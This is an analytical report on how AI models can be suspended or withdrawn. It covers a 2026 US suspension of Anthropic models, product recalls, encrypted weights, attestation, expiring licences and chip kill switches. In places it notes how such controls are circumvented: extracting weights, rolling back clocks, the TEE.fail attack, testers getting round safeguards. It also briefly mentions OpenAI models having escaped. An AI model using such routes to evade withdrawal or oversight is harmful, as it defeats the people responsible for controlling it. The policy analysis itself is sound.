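The suspension affected many people, but most of them only slightly. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* attributes the limited immediate impact to Fable 5 having been available for only three days. Few companies had built anything important on it. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, so customers could return to what they had been using the previous week.

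Some groups lost more, including Legion, which employed Canadian programmers working from Canada and whose platform depended on Anthropic's models. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind in AI can't catch up. This is a claim in a lawsuit, and it is hard to believe that a company could have become that dependent on Fable 5 in three days. Its complaint about falling behind is also weaker because its competitors had lost the model too.

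The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating both models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that cyber defenders in allied countries also lost access. The order was meant to improve security, but it interrupted the work of some of the people who test dangerous models and repair the flaws they find. Nobody has published a count of the vulnerabilities that stayed unpatched as a result.

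The best available numbers come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an essay on a personal website, calculates that Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. Over the same period, the share of Z.AI's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The essay concludes that customers switched to Z.AI because of the suspension.

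The figures are weaker evidence than they look. Z.AI released the cheap and capable GLM-5.2 in the same week that the suspension began to take effect, and it would have attracted customers anyway. The starting share of zero also contradicts the essay's own daily figures, which imply that an older GLM model had nearly 2%. Total traffic was growing too. Anthropic's traffic rose by about a fifth, from about 4.6 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the week before Fable 5's release to 5.6 trillion in the last full week of June.

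None of this shows that a suspension after a year of use would be equally mild. Gartner advised companies to identify in advance the tasks that need a leading model, because a person may be the only substitute for the model on some of them.

### How other governments responded

Britain's House of Lords discussed the shutdown on 16 June. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) transcribes the exchange. The government minister stressed that the models were unavailable in the United States too, said that Britain was in touch with Washington, and declined to comment on American export decisions. Several peers wanted more than the minister offered.

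One peer called Britain's growing reliance on American companies in health, education and security a critical vulnerability. Another thought the US government had no hidden agenda and had used the legislation available to it. A third wanted Britain to have power over the models as well as access to them. This peer said the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent a release. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but did not take up the request.

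Jade Leung, the British prime minister's AI adviser, had predicted in her 2019 doctoral thesis that states would use export controls to restrict AI companies for national security reasons (New Statesman, 2026).

On 17 June, at the G7 summit France was hosting in Évian-les-Bains, Amodei sat next to President Emmanuel Macron at a round table, across from Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. The seating may have reflected French sympathies, but nobody regained access as a result.

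Canada's clearest loss was that Legion's Canadian programmers could no longer use Mythos for their work. Canada's finance minister had called the model "the unknown unknown" before the US government cut anyone off, but he was referring to its hacking abilities. Many governments feared what Mythos could do to their banks and wanted access to it so that they could find the weaknesses first.

For Britain and the EU, the more lasting change may have come in the autumn. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos 5 before its release, did not get to test its successor, Mythos 5.1. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access to the new model either. No export directive was in force by then. The June order may have made Anthropic more careful about foreign access, or the company may have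 had other reasons. Either way, a country can lose access to a new model because nobody offers it, without an outage that would prompt debate in its parliament. European plans to spend more on AI under local control predate the suspension, though it gave their supporters a vivid example.

The US government also used a softer kind of control when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. OpenAI did so on 26 June, although Altman publicly objected to the government choosing who gets access to AI. A restriction before release disrupts customers less than a withdrawal afterwards, because they don't need to replace a model they never had.

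### When the Pentagon feared its supplier

Earlier in 2026 the US government had itself been a customer worried about its AI supplier. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, after the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before.

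The label barred the armed forces from using Claude and defence contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Contractors that had no dispute with Anthropic lost the tool for that work because their customer, the Pentagon, distrusted the supplier.

In court in March, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. Anthropic replied that it had no off switch. It said its staff could not access Claude once it was running in the government's secure systems, and that any update needed approval from both the government and the cloud host.

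Anthropic's answer is credible on shutdowns, because AWS keeps model providers out of the accounts that run their models, even on its ordinary commercial service. But Anthropic still trains each new version, so it can decide what that version will refuse to do, and it can decline to supply one. The Pentagon could test new versions for such refusals and keep an old version in case Anthropic withholds a new one, though an old model loses value quickly.

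The courts initially disagreed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the Pentagon's label. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel label under a different law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. That second label was still in force when the Fable directive arrived, and both cases were continuing in late June. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, welcomed the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, although the NSA, part of his department, had continued to use Mythos.

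## Remote deletion, disabling and recall of connected products

Makers of e-readers, phones, tractors and cars could remotely alter products after selling them long before AI companies could. They have used this power to delete books, lock stolen machinery and repair millions of vehicles. Records are especially good for cars because US law requires manufacturers to report how many recalled vehicles they have fixed.

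### How an update reaches a product

To prepare an over-the-air update, the maker's engineers build the new software and calculate a short fingerprint of the file. They sign the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number that only the maker holds. Each product leaves the factory with a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one.

The product periodically contacts the maker's update server and sends its model, serial number and software version. If a newer version exists for that product, the server offers it. Makers often send an update to a small share of their products first, to limit the damage from a bad one. The product downloads the file, recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one, a check that fails if even one character of the file has changed.

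Many products have room for two copies of their software. An update overwrites the copy that isn't running, and the product switches to it at the next restart. If the new copy won't start, the product returns to the old one. The product then reports its version to the server, so the maker can count how many products are running the update.

The signature stops criminals from installing their own software, and on a locked product it also stops the owner. If the maker goes bankrupt and nobody keeps the private key, nobody can issue an official repair.

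A product can also stop working without an update if its maker closes the servers it needs. A talking robot, for example, may have its own microphone, speaker and motors but rely on the maker's servers to process speech and choose replies, so it cannot reply once they close. Closing the servers affects every unit at once, while an update affects only products that are online and install it. The robot's owner has bought the hardware but still depends on the maker as much as someone renting a hosted model depends on its provider.

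### Products that makers deleted or abandoned

In July 2009 Amazon deleted George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from fewer than 2,000 Kindle e-readers. It had learned that the third party selling the books didn't have the rights, according to International Business Times' *Amazon settles Kindle lawsuit over 1984 copy*. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student, sued Amazon. The notes he had made on *1984* for his summer homework were useless without the text. Before the lawsuit, Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, had called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles", according to InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000*.

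The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* (2009) reports that Gawronski received a $30 gift certificate and that the $150,000 went to the lawyers, whose firm promised its share to charity. The settlement's more valuable term limited future deletions. Geoff Duncan, writing for Digital Trends, lists the cases in which Amazon may still delete a book: a court or regulator orders it, the file contains malicious code, or the customer wants a refund or never paid. The settlement therefore restricted Amazon's own discretion but still allowed remote deletion for security reasons or on government orders. An AI provider could make a similar promise about a model on customers' devices.

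Revolv sold a $299 hub that controlled home lights, locks and thermostats. The hub came with a "lifetime subscription", according to perzanow.ski's *FTC's Revolv investigation*. Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google, bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In early 2016 Nest told owners that the hub and its app would stop working on 15 May. Fortune (2016) puts the notice at 75 days, almost the same as OpenAI later gave Cursor. Unlike Cursor, which could switch to another company's models, Revolv owners had to buy a new hub.

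The announcement attracted little attention until one owner, Arlo Gilbert, attacked it in an essay in April. Nest offered to consider compensation case by case, and within a couple of weeks was offering full refunds. It shut the service down on 19 June. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, investigated whether the shutdown was an unfair practice. The FTC (2016) wrote in its closing letter that buyers would not reasonably expect the company to make their hubs unusable and could not have avoided the loss. The agency took no action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was refunding their price, but it added that closing the case did not mean Nest had obeyed the law.

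Humane's AI Pin, a $699 device worn on clothing, answered questions through a cloud service that cost another $24 a month. On 18 February 2025, Humane announced that HP was buying much of its business for $116 million and that the pins would stop connecting to its servers on 28 February. After that, owners could still check the battery level, but the pin could no longer answer questions. Humane offered refunds only for pins shipped since mid-November, so someone who had bought one at its launch in April 2024 got ten days' notice and no refund.

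Moxie was a $799 robot that talked with children and helped them practise social skills. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that a funding round had collapsed and that it would have to close. Parents had to explain to their children why the robot would stop talking. Embodied then released free software for running a server at home and an update that let Moxie connect to it. Owners had to install the update before Embodied's own servers shut down. The home server sent conversations to OpenAI's models through the owner's account, so families who made the switch still depended on a remote supplier, though a much more stable one.

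News outlets favour cases that anger people, so these four can't show how often makers abandon products. They suggest, though, that customers get more from a company with money and a reputation to protect. Amazon and Nest could afford to reverse course, while Embodied could offer only software. Klein and colleagues point out that a supplier behaves well to protect its future business, but that incentive disappears when the supplier is going out of business. A customer who depends on a small AI company therefore has at least as much reason to worry about bankruptcy as about deliberate cut-offs.

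### Disabling a dangerous phone and a stolen tractor

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 went on sale in August 2016 with batteries that could catch fire. Samsung replaced the first phones, but some of the replacements caught fire too, and in October it recalled all 1.9 million sold in the United States. By then it had received 96 American reports of overheating, 13 of them involving burns.

More than 93% of the recalled phones had come back by early December. To deal with the rest, at most about 133,000, Samsung announced an update that would stop them charging. Verizon, one of the mobile networks that had to deliver it, refused at first because it didn't want to leave customers without a working phone during the holiday travel season, when they might need to call for help. Verizon agreed to send the update on 5 January 2017, but in mid-January it said thousands of its customers were still using the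 phone. It planned to redirect their outgoing calls, except emergency calls, to customer service.

Samsung and Verizon disagreed over the same trade-off as in the formula earlier in this account, since Samsung was concerned about fires and Verizon about people who would be cut off. The last few per cent of a recall can also be slow. Samsung could identify every phone and had offered a refund or exchange, but the remaining users had mostly ignored or rejected months of warnings.

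In the spring of 2022, soldiers in Russian-occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, took 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer. CNN reported on 1 May that some had travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked the machines remotely. The owners could also track them by GPS. CNN's source, an unnamed local businessman, said the thieves were looking for specialists to bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

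Each harvester had its own identity and connection, so the lock disabled the stolen machines without affecting any other farmer's. Legitimate farmers still have reason to worry, because the same function could immobilise a harvester over an unpaid bill or a sanctions order, and a court might not rule in time for the harvest.

### How many cars a recall reaches

In a conventional recall, the carmaker writes to owners and offers a free repair at a dealership. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) notes that federal law doesn't require private owners to get the repair. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, tracks the *completion rate*, the share of recalled vehicles that the maker has fixed or found not to need fixing, excluding scrapped, stolen or exported vehicles.

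NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls that the major makers of cars and light trucks issued between 2010 and 2022. By the fifth quarterly report, owners had brought in 61% of the vehicles for repair. The rate was roughly 80% when a remedy was ready within 60 days and roughly 50% when it took a year. A slow fix therefore reaches a smaller share of vehicles as well as arriving later, although reach and time are independent terms in the formula.

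Many vehicle owners never hear about a recall. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) cites one manufacturer's finding that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not have been getting its notices. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. Among people who do know about a recall, about 40% say they didn't get the repair because it was inconvenient.

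A software recall can fix a car without the owner having to read a letter or drive to a repair shop. Tesla offers the best comparison because it has carried out both software and physical recalls. In 2024 it recalled 1,849,638 cars whose software might not notice an unlatched hood, which could fly up and block the driver's view. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows that Tesla had fixed 90% of them by its first report, that October. For a seat-belt defect that needed a physical repair, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025) shows that Tesla had fixed only 74% of the cars by its fourth report.

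The table compares six Tesla recalls as of their eighth quarterly reports. The Autopilot figure comes from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), and the other 2023 recalls appear in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*.

| Tesla recall | Cars | Remedy | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlatched hood, 2024 | 1,849,638 | Over-the-air update | 99.3% |
| Autopilot controls, 2023 | 2,031,220 | Over-the-air update | 98.8% |
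| Full Self-Driving beta, 2023 | 362,758 | Over-the-air update | 96.5% |
| Seat-belt anchor, 2023 | 15,869 | Physical repair | 87.4% |
| Steering wheel, 2023 | 137 | Physical repair | 76.6% |
| Second-row seat frame, 2023 | 3,470 | Physical repair | 74.3% |

NHTSA warns against comparing completion rates across recalls because parts shortages and differences between vehicles affect the rates. It also can't verify the numbers makers submit. Comparing Tesla's 99% with the industry-wide 61% would exaggerate the benefit of software updates, because Tesla's cars are fairly new and NHTSA puts the usual rate for vehicles up to three years old at about 87%. The table better supports a gain of roughly 10 to 25 percentage points, achieved much faster. The physical recalls were also very small, and a large one might have produced different results.

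Almost two years after Tesla began notifying owners, 99.3% of the recalled cars had the hood update, but 13,006 still lacked it. Some may be in storage or without a connection. Teslarati quotes NHTSA as saying that a software fix still counts as a recall partly because owners need to know about it in case the download fails or the repair doesn't work.

### When the update installs but the fault remains

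A completion rate does not show the second of those dangers. Tesla issued the Autopilot recall after NHTSA had spent more than two years studying crashes in which drivers relied too heavily on the system. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the defect as controls that might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The update added more prominent warnings and further checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

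Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its vehicles, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to accept an update. In November 2025 it said it had finished installing software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. A year later NHTSA began reviewing that repair in 2,895 vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents happened after the update. Apparently the update reached every car but didn't fully fix the problem.

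On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its whole fleet. In the collision that led to one of them, a robotaxi was following a police officer's hand signals when something briefly obstructed the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

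Waymo had more trouble fixing robotaxis that drove into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a repair. Its interim remedy, keeping the cars off freeways, still let passengers travel on city streets, which makes it one of the milder corrections that O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

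Waymo could presumably have imposed that restriction in October. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents, which may be why it waited, but construction workers were in some of the closed lanes. As with OpenAI's escaped models in July, the company had complete technical control, and most of the delay came from deciding whether to use it.

A longer or wider suspension could also do harm. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds for the trips it cancelled, passengers who switched to ordinary taxis faced more danger, and the formula's q, the share of harm that substitutes would cause anyway, could exceed 1. But Waymo's figure covers its driving in general, so it is weak evidence of the risk to someone repairing a freeway at night.

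### What buyers learn before they pay

A buyer can't easily judge these risks without knowing how long the maker will support the product. In November 2024, FTC staff looked up 184 connected products, from hearing aids to door locks. For 163 of them (about 89%), the maker's product page gave no period for software updates. Staff warned that leaving this out could break US warranty law for some products and could also count as deceptive. The survey covered web pages, so it doesn't show how long those makers provided updates.

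Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of most consumer connected products to publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Makers can choose a short period, provided they state it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act came into force two weeks after the FTC survey. From 11 December 2027, makers must tell buyers the month and year support ends. They must normally fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

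Both laws cover security updates, but neither directly obliges a maker to keep running the servers a product needs. A Moxie with five years of promised security fixes would still have stopped talking when Embodied ran out of money. A buyer of such a product would also need to know which functions work without the server and whether the maker has arranged for anyone to take over the server.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

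An on-device model built into one maker's product is much like Tesla's software. The maker can change it through a signed update, as phone makers do with AI features, and can count the devices the update has reached. Humane's pins and the Moxie robots depended on hosted models, so what happened to their owners could also happen to anyone whose product sends its requests to an AI provider.

The comparison with product recalls fails once people have downloaded an open-weight model, because nobody knows how many copies exist and so nobody could calculate a completion rate. Tesla knows that 13,006 cars still need the hood update because every car has a serial number. A publisher of weights can count downloads, but one person may copy the file to a thousand machines while another deletes it without using it.

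The file also has no update channel of its own. People run it in programs written by many groups, and those programs don't need to contact the publisher. A publisher can sign the weights so that users can check they are genuine, but the signature doesn't stop anyone from altering them and running the result. A car's computer, by contrast, rejects software without the maker's signature.

Governments can also reach cars without depending on the maker. After defective Takata airbags killed people in several countries, Australia refused to register vehicles that still had them, and 99.9% of the affected vehicles were eventually dealt with. That rate is as high as for any of Tesla's software recalls, and the approach worked on old cars with no internet connection. It relied on number plates, inspections and public roads. An open-weight model on a private computer has no equivalent of these, although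 one running in a large data centre is easier to find.

Owners' motives also differ. Most drivers want a hood that stays shut, so probably few of them avoid an update to keep the defect. But someone using an AI model to cause harm may want the behaviour that the update removes. Suppose 10,000 phones contain Heron, the imaginary model that gives dangerous chemical instructions, and 50 of their owners want those instructions. An update that reached 99% of the phones would leave 100 unchanged. If all 50 had disconnected their phones to avoid the update, it would have prevented none of the deliberate misuse.

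## How far on-device and on-premises models can be withdrawn

Vendors can make it harder for an owner to keep a withdrawn model by staying offline. For example, they can design the model to need a key from their server each time it starts, or a licence that expires unless they renew it. As long as the owner can't get around these mechanisms, the vendor has some of a hosted provider's control over a copy on someone else's machine.

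### Turning off a feature or replacing a file

A *feature flag* is a setting that a vendor can change from its server after selling the product. An app downloads a short list of settings, perhaps every few hours, and checks it before offering each feature. If the vendor switches an AI feature off in the list, the feature disappears after the next download, though the model stays on the phone. The vendor can do this for a single country or version of the app. The owner usually can't refuse without blocking the app's connection. A phone that goes offline keeps its last settings, unless the developer has programmed the feature to stop when those settings get too old.

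Apple used a slower method in January 2025, when it paused its AI summaries of news alerts. The summaries had turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested", and had wrongly attributed to the BBC a report that a man had shot himself. The programmer Willison (2024) understood that a small Apple model on the phone wrote the summaries. The BBC complained in December. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* recounts that Apple replied only in January, promising to make the AI's role clearer. After more criticism, Apple disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

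Apple told Silicon Republic (2025) that the pause came with test versions of its next operating systems, including iOS 18.3. The finished version of iOS 18.3 came out on 27 January. Owners who put off installing it would have kept getting the faulty summaries, whereas a feature flag could have turned them off on most phones within hours. But the pause was well targeted, because other kinds of apps kept their summaries.

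Google can replace the Gemini Nano model file. On Android phones, a system service called AICore manages the model for all the apps that use it. Chrome manages its own copy, and users don't find out when it changes. When Ellis (2025), a developer, asked how to tell which version was installed, Google's Thomas Steiner said that Chrome also deliberately hides the version from websites' code.

Chrome users have gained some power to refuse the model. In *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (2025), a user had switched off every Gemini Nano option they could find, but the file still came back. Steiner replied that Chrome's scam detection also used the model and that he knew of no way to turn that off. In February 2026, Google began offering a simple setting to disable the model. It told 9to5Google, in a statement that SarkariForms reproduces, that once a user does this, the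 model "will no longer download or update". The setting doesn't let a user keep the current version and refuse the next one.

### Keys that a server releases

Deleting a file is unnecessary if nobody can read it without the vendor's help. A vendor can arrange this as follows:

1. The vendor encrypts the weights and ships the scrambled file.
2. When the program starts, it identifies itself to the vendor's server and asks for the key.
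3. The server checks the customer's account and the version of the model.
4. If both are acceptable, the server sends the key, and the program decrypts the weights into the machine's memory.

The vendor withdraws the model by stopping the server from sending keys. A running copy already has its key, so the owner can delay the effect by not restarting the machine. Disconnecting the machine doesn't help for long, because it can't start the model again while offline.

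The last step is the weak point because the owner's machine has to hold readable weights to use them.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined how well app developers protected their models. The researchers searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran a machine-learning model on the phone. Developers had not encrypted the model in 602 of these apps (41%). The researchers recovered models from 66% of the protected apps they tried. Because many apps use a model from the same supplier, 18 recovered models affected 347 apps, or 43% of all protected apps.

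Sun and colleagues deliberately kept their tools simple, so an expert might have recovered more. But the study is almost seven years old and covers small models for jobs such as recognising faces and reading bank cards. Later research does not suggest that the problem has gone away. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a tool, DeMistify, that could run 82.73% of the models its developers studied in mobile apps. This figure is a share of models rather than apps, so it doesn't show that protection got worse.

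*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), which has the newest figures, examined 1,137 model files and related items from Apple's own software and found readable weights in 368 of them. The researchers recognised no encryption on any of the 368, and they altered weights on a test device running iOS 26.1. The exposed weights averaged only about 1.3 megabytes per file, so most of these models are tiny, and Apple may have seen little reason to hide them.

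A single extraction can defeat a vendor's attempt to withdraw a model. If someone recovers the weights and posts them, that copy runs without a key from the vendor. The vendor is then in much the same position as a publisher of open weights. Encryption still lets the vendor withdraw the model from most owners, who will never try to extract it and will lose it when the vendor stops sending keys.

### Proof of what a machine is running

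*Confidential computing* tries to remove the weak point by keeping the weights encrypted in memory, where only the protected program can use them. It relies on *attestation*, a hardware proof of what a machine is running. In a typical arrangement:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a private key that its maker built in and the owner can't read.
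3. The vendor's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.
4. If the fingerprint is on the list, the server releases the key to the weights.

The vendor can withdraw one version by taking its fingerprint off the list. An owner who alters the program, perhaps to remove a safety filter, changes its fingerprint and gets no key. If the owner refuses the check, the model won't start. A disconnected machine can keep running until it restarts, unless the program requires periodic checks.

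The same encryption also benefits customers by hiding their prompts. Distributed Cloud is Google's system for customers' own buildings, and in its material on the connected version of Gemini there, Google describes confidential machines and remote attestation as protecting both weights and prompts. Google has worked with Nvidia on the hardware, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support confidential computing.

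Phones have less room for this kind of protection. *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes running language models inside TrustZone, a part of many phone processors that the main operating system can't read. The researchers used a version of Llama 3 8B whose weights take up about 8 gigabytes, and found that a straightforward design would take extra time and memory. A phone maker would have to decide whether stronger control over the model is worth a slower assistant.

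Attestation also depends on the security of the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain secrets from current Intel and AMD confidential-computing systems. This matters more on a customer's premises than in a provider's data centre, because the customer has physical access to the server. Few customers would attempt the attack, but a government that seized the machines might.

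### Licences that expire

An *offline licence* lets a model start without contacting a server. The vendor signs a small file that names a machine and an expiry date, and the program checks both before it runs. A site with no connection can bring in renewals on a disk. To withdraw the model, the vendor stops issuing renewals. The owner can't forge one without the vendor's private key, but can get around the expiry date by setting back the machine's clock, unless the clock is protected from changes.

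How quickly a model stops depends on when each machine renews its licence. Suppose a licence lasts 30 days and each connected machine contacts the vendor daily. At each contact, the vendor's server either renews the licence for 30 days or cancels it immediately. Once the vendor decides to withdraw the model, a connected machine stops within a day, or after half a day on average. A machine that goes offline just after renewing runs for another 30 days, and one that has already been offline for 20 days when the vendor decides runs for another 10.

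Now suppose machines contact the vendor only when their licences expire. If the expiry dates are spread evenly, each licence has between 0 and 30 days left, so machines stop after 15 days on average. Being connected makes no difference, because no machine checks before its licence expires.

The table applies the earlier formula to these delays, using the same hypothetical flaw. The last column shows what an unwanted withdrawal, announced the same day, would cost a customer who loses $50,000 a day and needs ten days to switch.

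| Arrangement | Average delay | Safety value per year | Average loss per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily contact, machine connected | Half a day | $49.75 million | $475,000 |
| Contact only at expiry | 15 days | $42.5 million | About $83,000 |
| Daily contact, machine offline since renewing | 30 days | $35 million | None |

Losses vary widely around the $83,000 average. Two-thirds of customers have at least ten days left on their licences and lose nothing, while a customer whose licence expires that night loses $500,000.

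A longer delay before withdrawal takes effect lets a dangerous model do more harm, but it also gives customers notice. To balance the two, a contract could allow immediate cancellation only for a serious safety fault and let licences run out in a commercial dispute. The customer would still have to trust the vendor's description of the fault, or agree in advance on a third party to judge it.

A 30-day licence would have stopped the offline factory's copy of Heron within 30 days, even if nobody there had acted on the vendor's warning. But if the vendor went bankrupt and nobody could sign renewals, the factory would lose a working model.

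### Gemini without a connection

Early users of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud included three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media. Google can't remotely shut down the air-gapped version, but it has other ways to end a customer's use of Gemini.

A means of withdrawing the model can be built into the machine. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* describes an appliance that loses the model when it turns off. If someone breaches its confidential-computing protection, the appliance also records a marker and has to go back to Google, Dell or another supplier. One person involved said it "does time bomb itself if something goes wrong". A false alarm would therefore leave the customer without the model until a supplier dealt with the machine. The appliance has to connect briefly over a private channel to receive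 a new version of Gemini, so a customer that never reconnects keeps its old version.

The contract gives Google more power than the technology does. Google's service terms for the air-gapped product require customers to limit who can reach the models, keep access logs and secure the rooms. If a customer breaches these terms, Google "may immediately suspend or terminate Customer's use of any or all Google Models". It can also suspend an AI service over "any suspected violation" of its bans on reverse engineering and on building competing products. These clauses give the customer no time to correct the problem. Parler's contract with AWS similarly allowed immediate termination.

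Google would still need someone to carry out the suspension. Under the terms, Google offers Gemini only as part of a system it operates, and the models "are not licensed to Customer". Google is therefore selling a hosted service that runs in the customer's building. An operator can stop a machine by hand without a network connection, but a government in a dispute with Google could presumably keep Google's operators out of the room.

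Customers that run other Google software themselves on the air-gapped system must install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice, so they can't lawfully keep an old version for long. Google can normally end maintenance with a year's notice, or require an earlier upgrade to deal with a serious security risk or comply with the law. When the subscription ends, the customer must "stop using all Software and delete all copies". Unless Google has a way to check, it has to trust the customer to do this.

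The terms require the customer to delete Google's models when the contract ends, including versions it has fine-tuned on its own data. Google promises not to use those versions, but the customer still loses the work that went into them. That work is a clear case of the specific investment that Williamson described. The terms also forbid using generative AI for clinical purposes, so a hospital could use this product for scheduling but not to sort urgent cases.

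### Switches in the chips

The controls described so far each protect one vendor's model. A switch in an AI chip could stop any model running on it, including open weights on a private server. One possible design would give the chip its own expiring licence, and the chip would slow down or stop if nobody renewed it. Whoever signed the renewals could shut down all the work in a data centre in another country, including harmless work.

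In August 2025, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rejected the idea of building kill switches into chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip as a historical example. This American encryption chip from 1993 gave the government its own way to decrypt messages, and researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It does not object to remotely wiping a lost phone, because that feature is optional and the owner controls it.

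Nvidia is right that a stolen signing key could do enormous damage, and the damage would be worse the better a chip switch worked. Its other arguments are less convincing. A switch could be limited to chips for AI data centres, leaving out the processors in CT scanners and air-traffic radar that Nvidia mentions. The Clipper Chip, which Nvidia also cites, was a way to read messages rather than to stop machines. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese officials were already alleging that its chips contained backdoors, as Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes.

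The same Slashdot item describes the Chip Security Act, the bill Nvidia seemed to have in mind. A bipartisan group in Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China, and the original text left room for remote kill switches. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office.

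*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, June 2026), proposed for the annual defence bill, would make the Commerce Department require some means of checking whether exported AI chips had gone to forbidden destinations. On-site audits could qualify, as could regular confirmations from trusted American companies that all their chips are accounted for. The amendment expressly does not direct the department to require features that may limit a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

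"Directs" is weaker than "allows", so a future administration might still try to require a switch. Under Huizenga's text, the department would have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and could then require some of them. A chipmaker could argue with good reason that Congress had explicitly said it did not want kill switches.

Another option in the text is a location check based on how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, because network congestion may have caused the delay. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*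 that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. A location check can't stop a chip, but a government can use it to decide where to send inspectors or which company to pressure.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

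Nvidia has since moved towards tracking its chips without waiting for a law. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to verify where its chips are. They will have to use Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which can also track processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This makes the association's doubts about feasibility harder to believe, at least for large cloud companies that cooperate, though smugglers have good reason not to.

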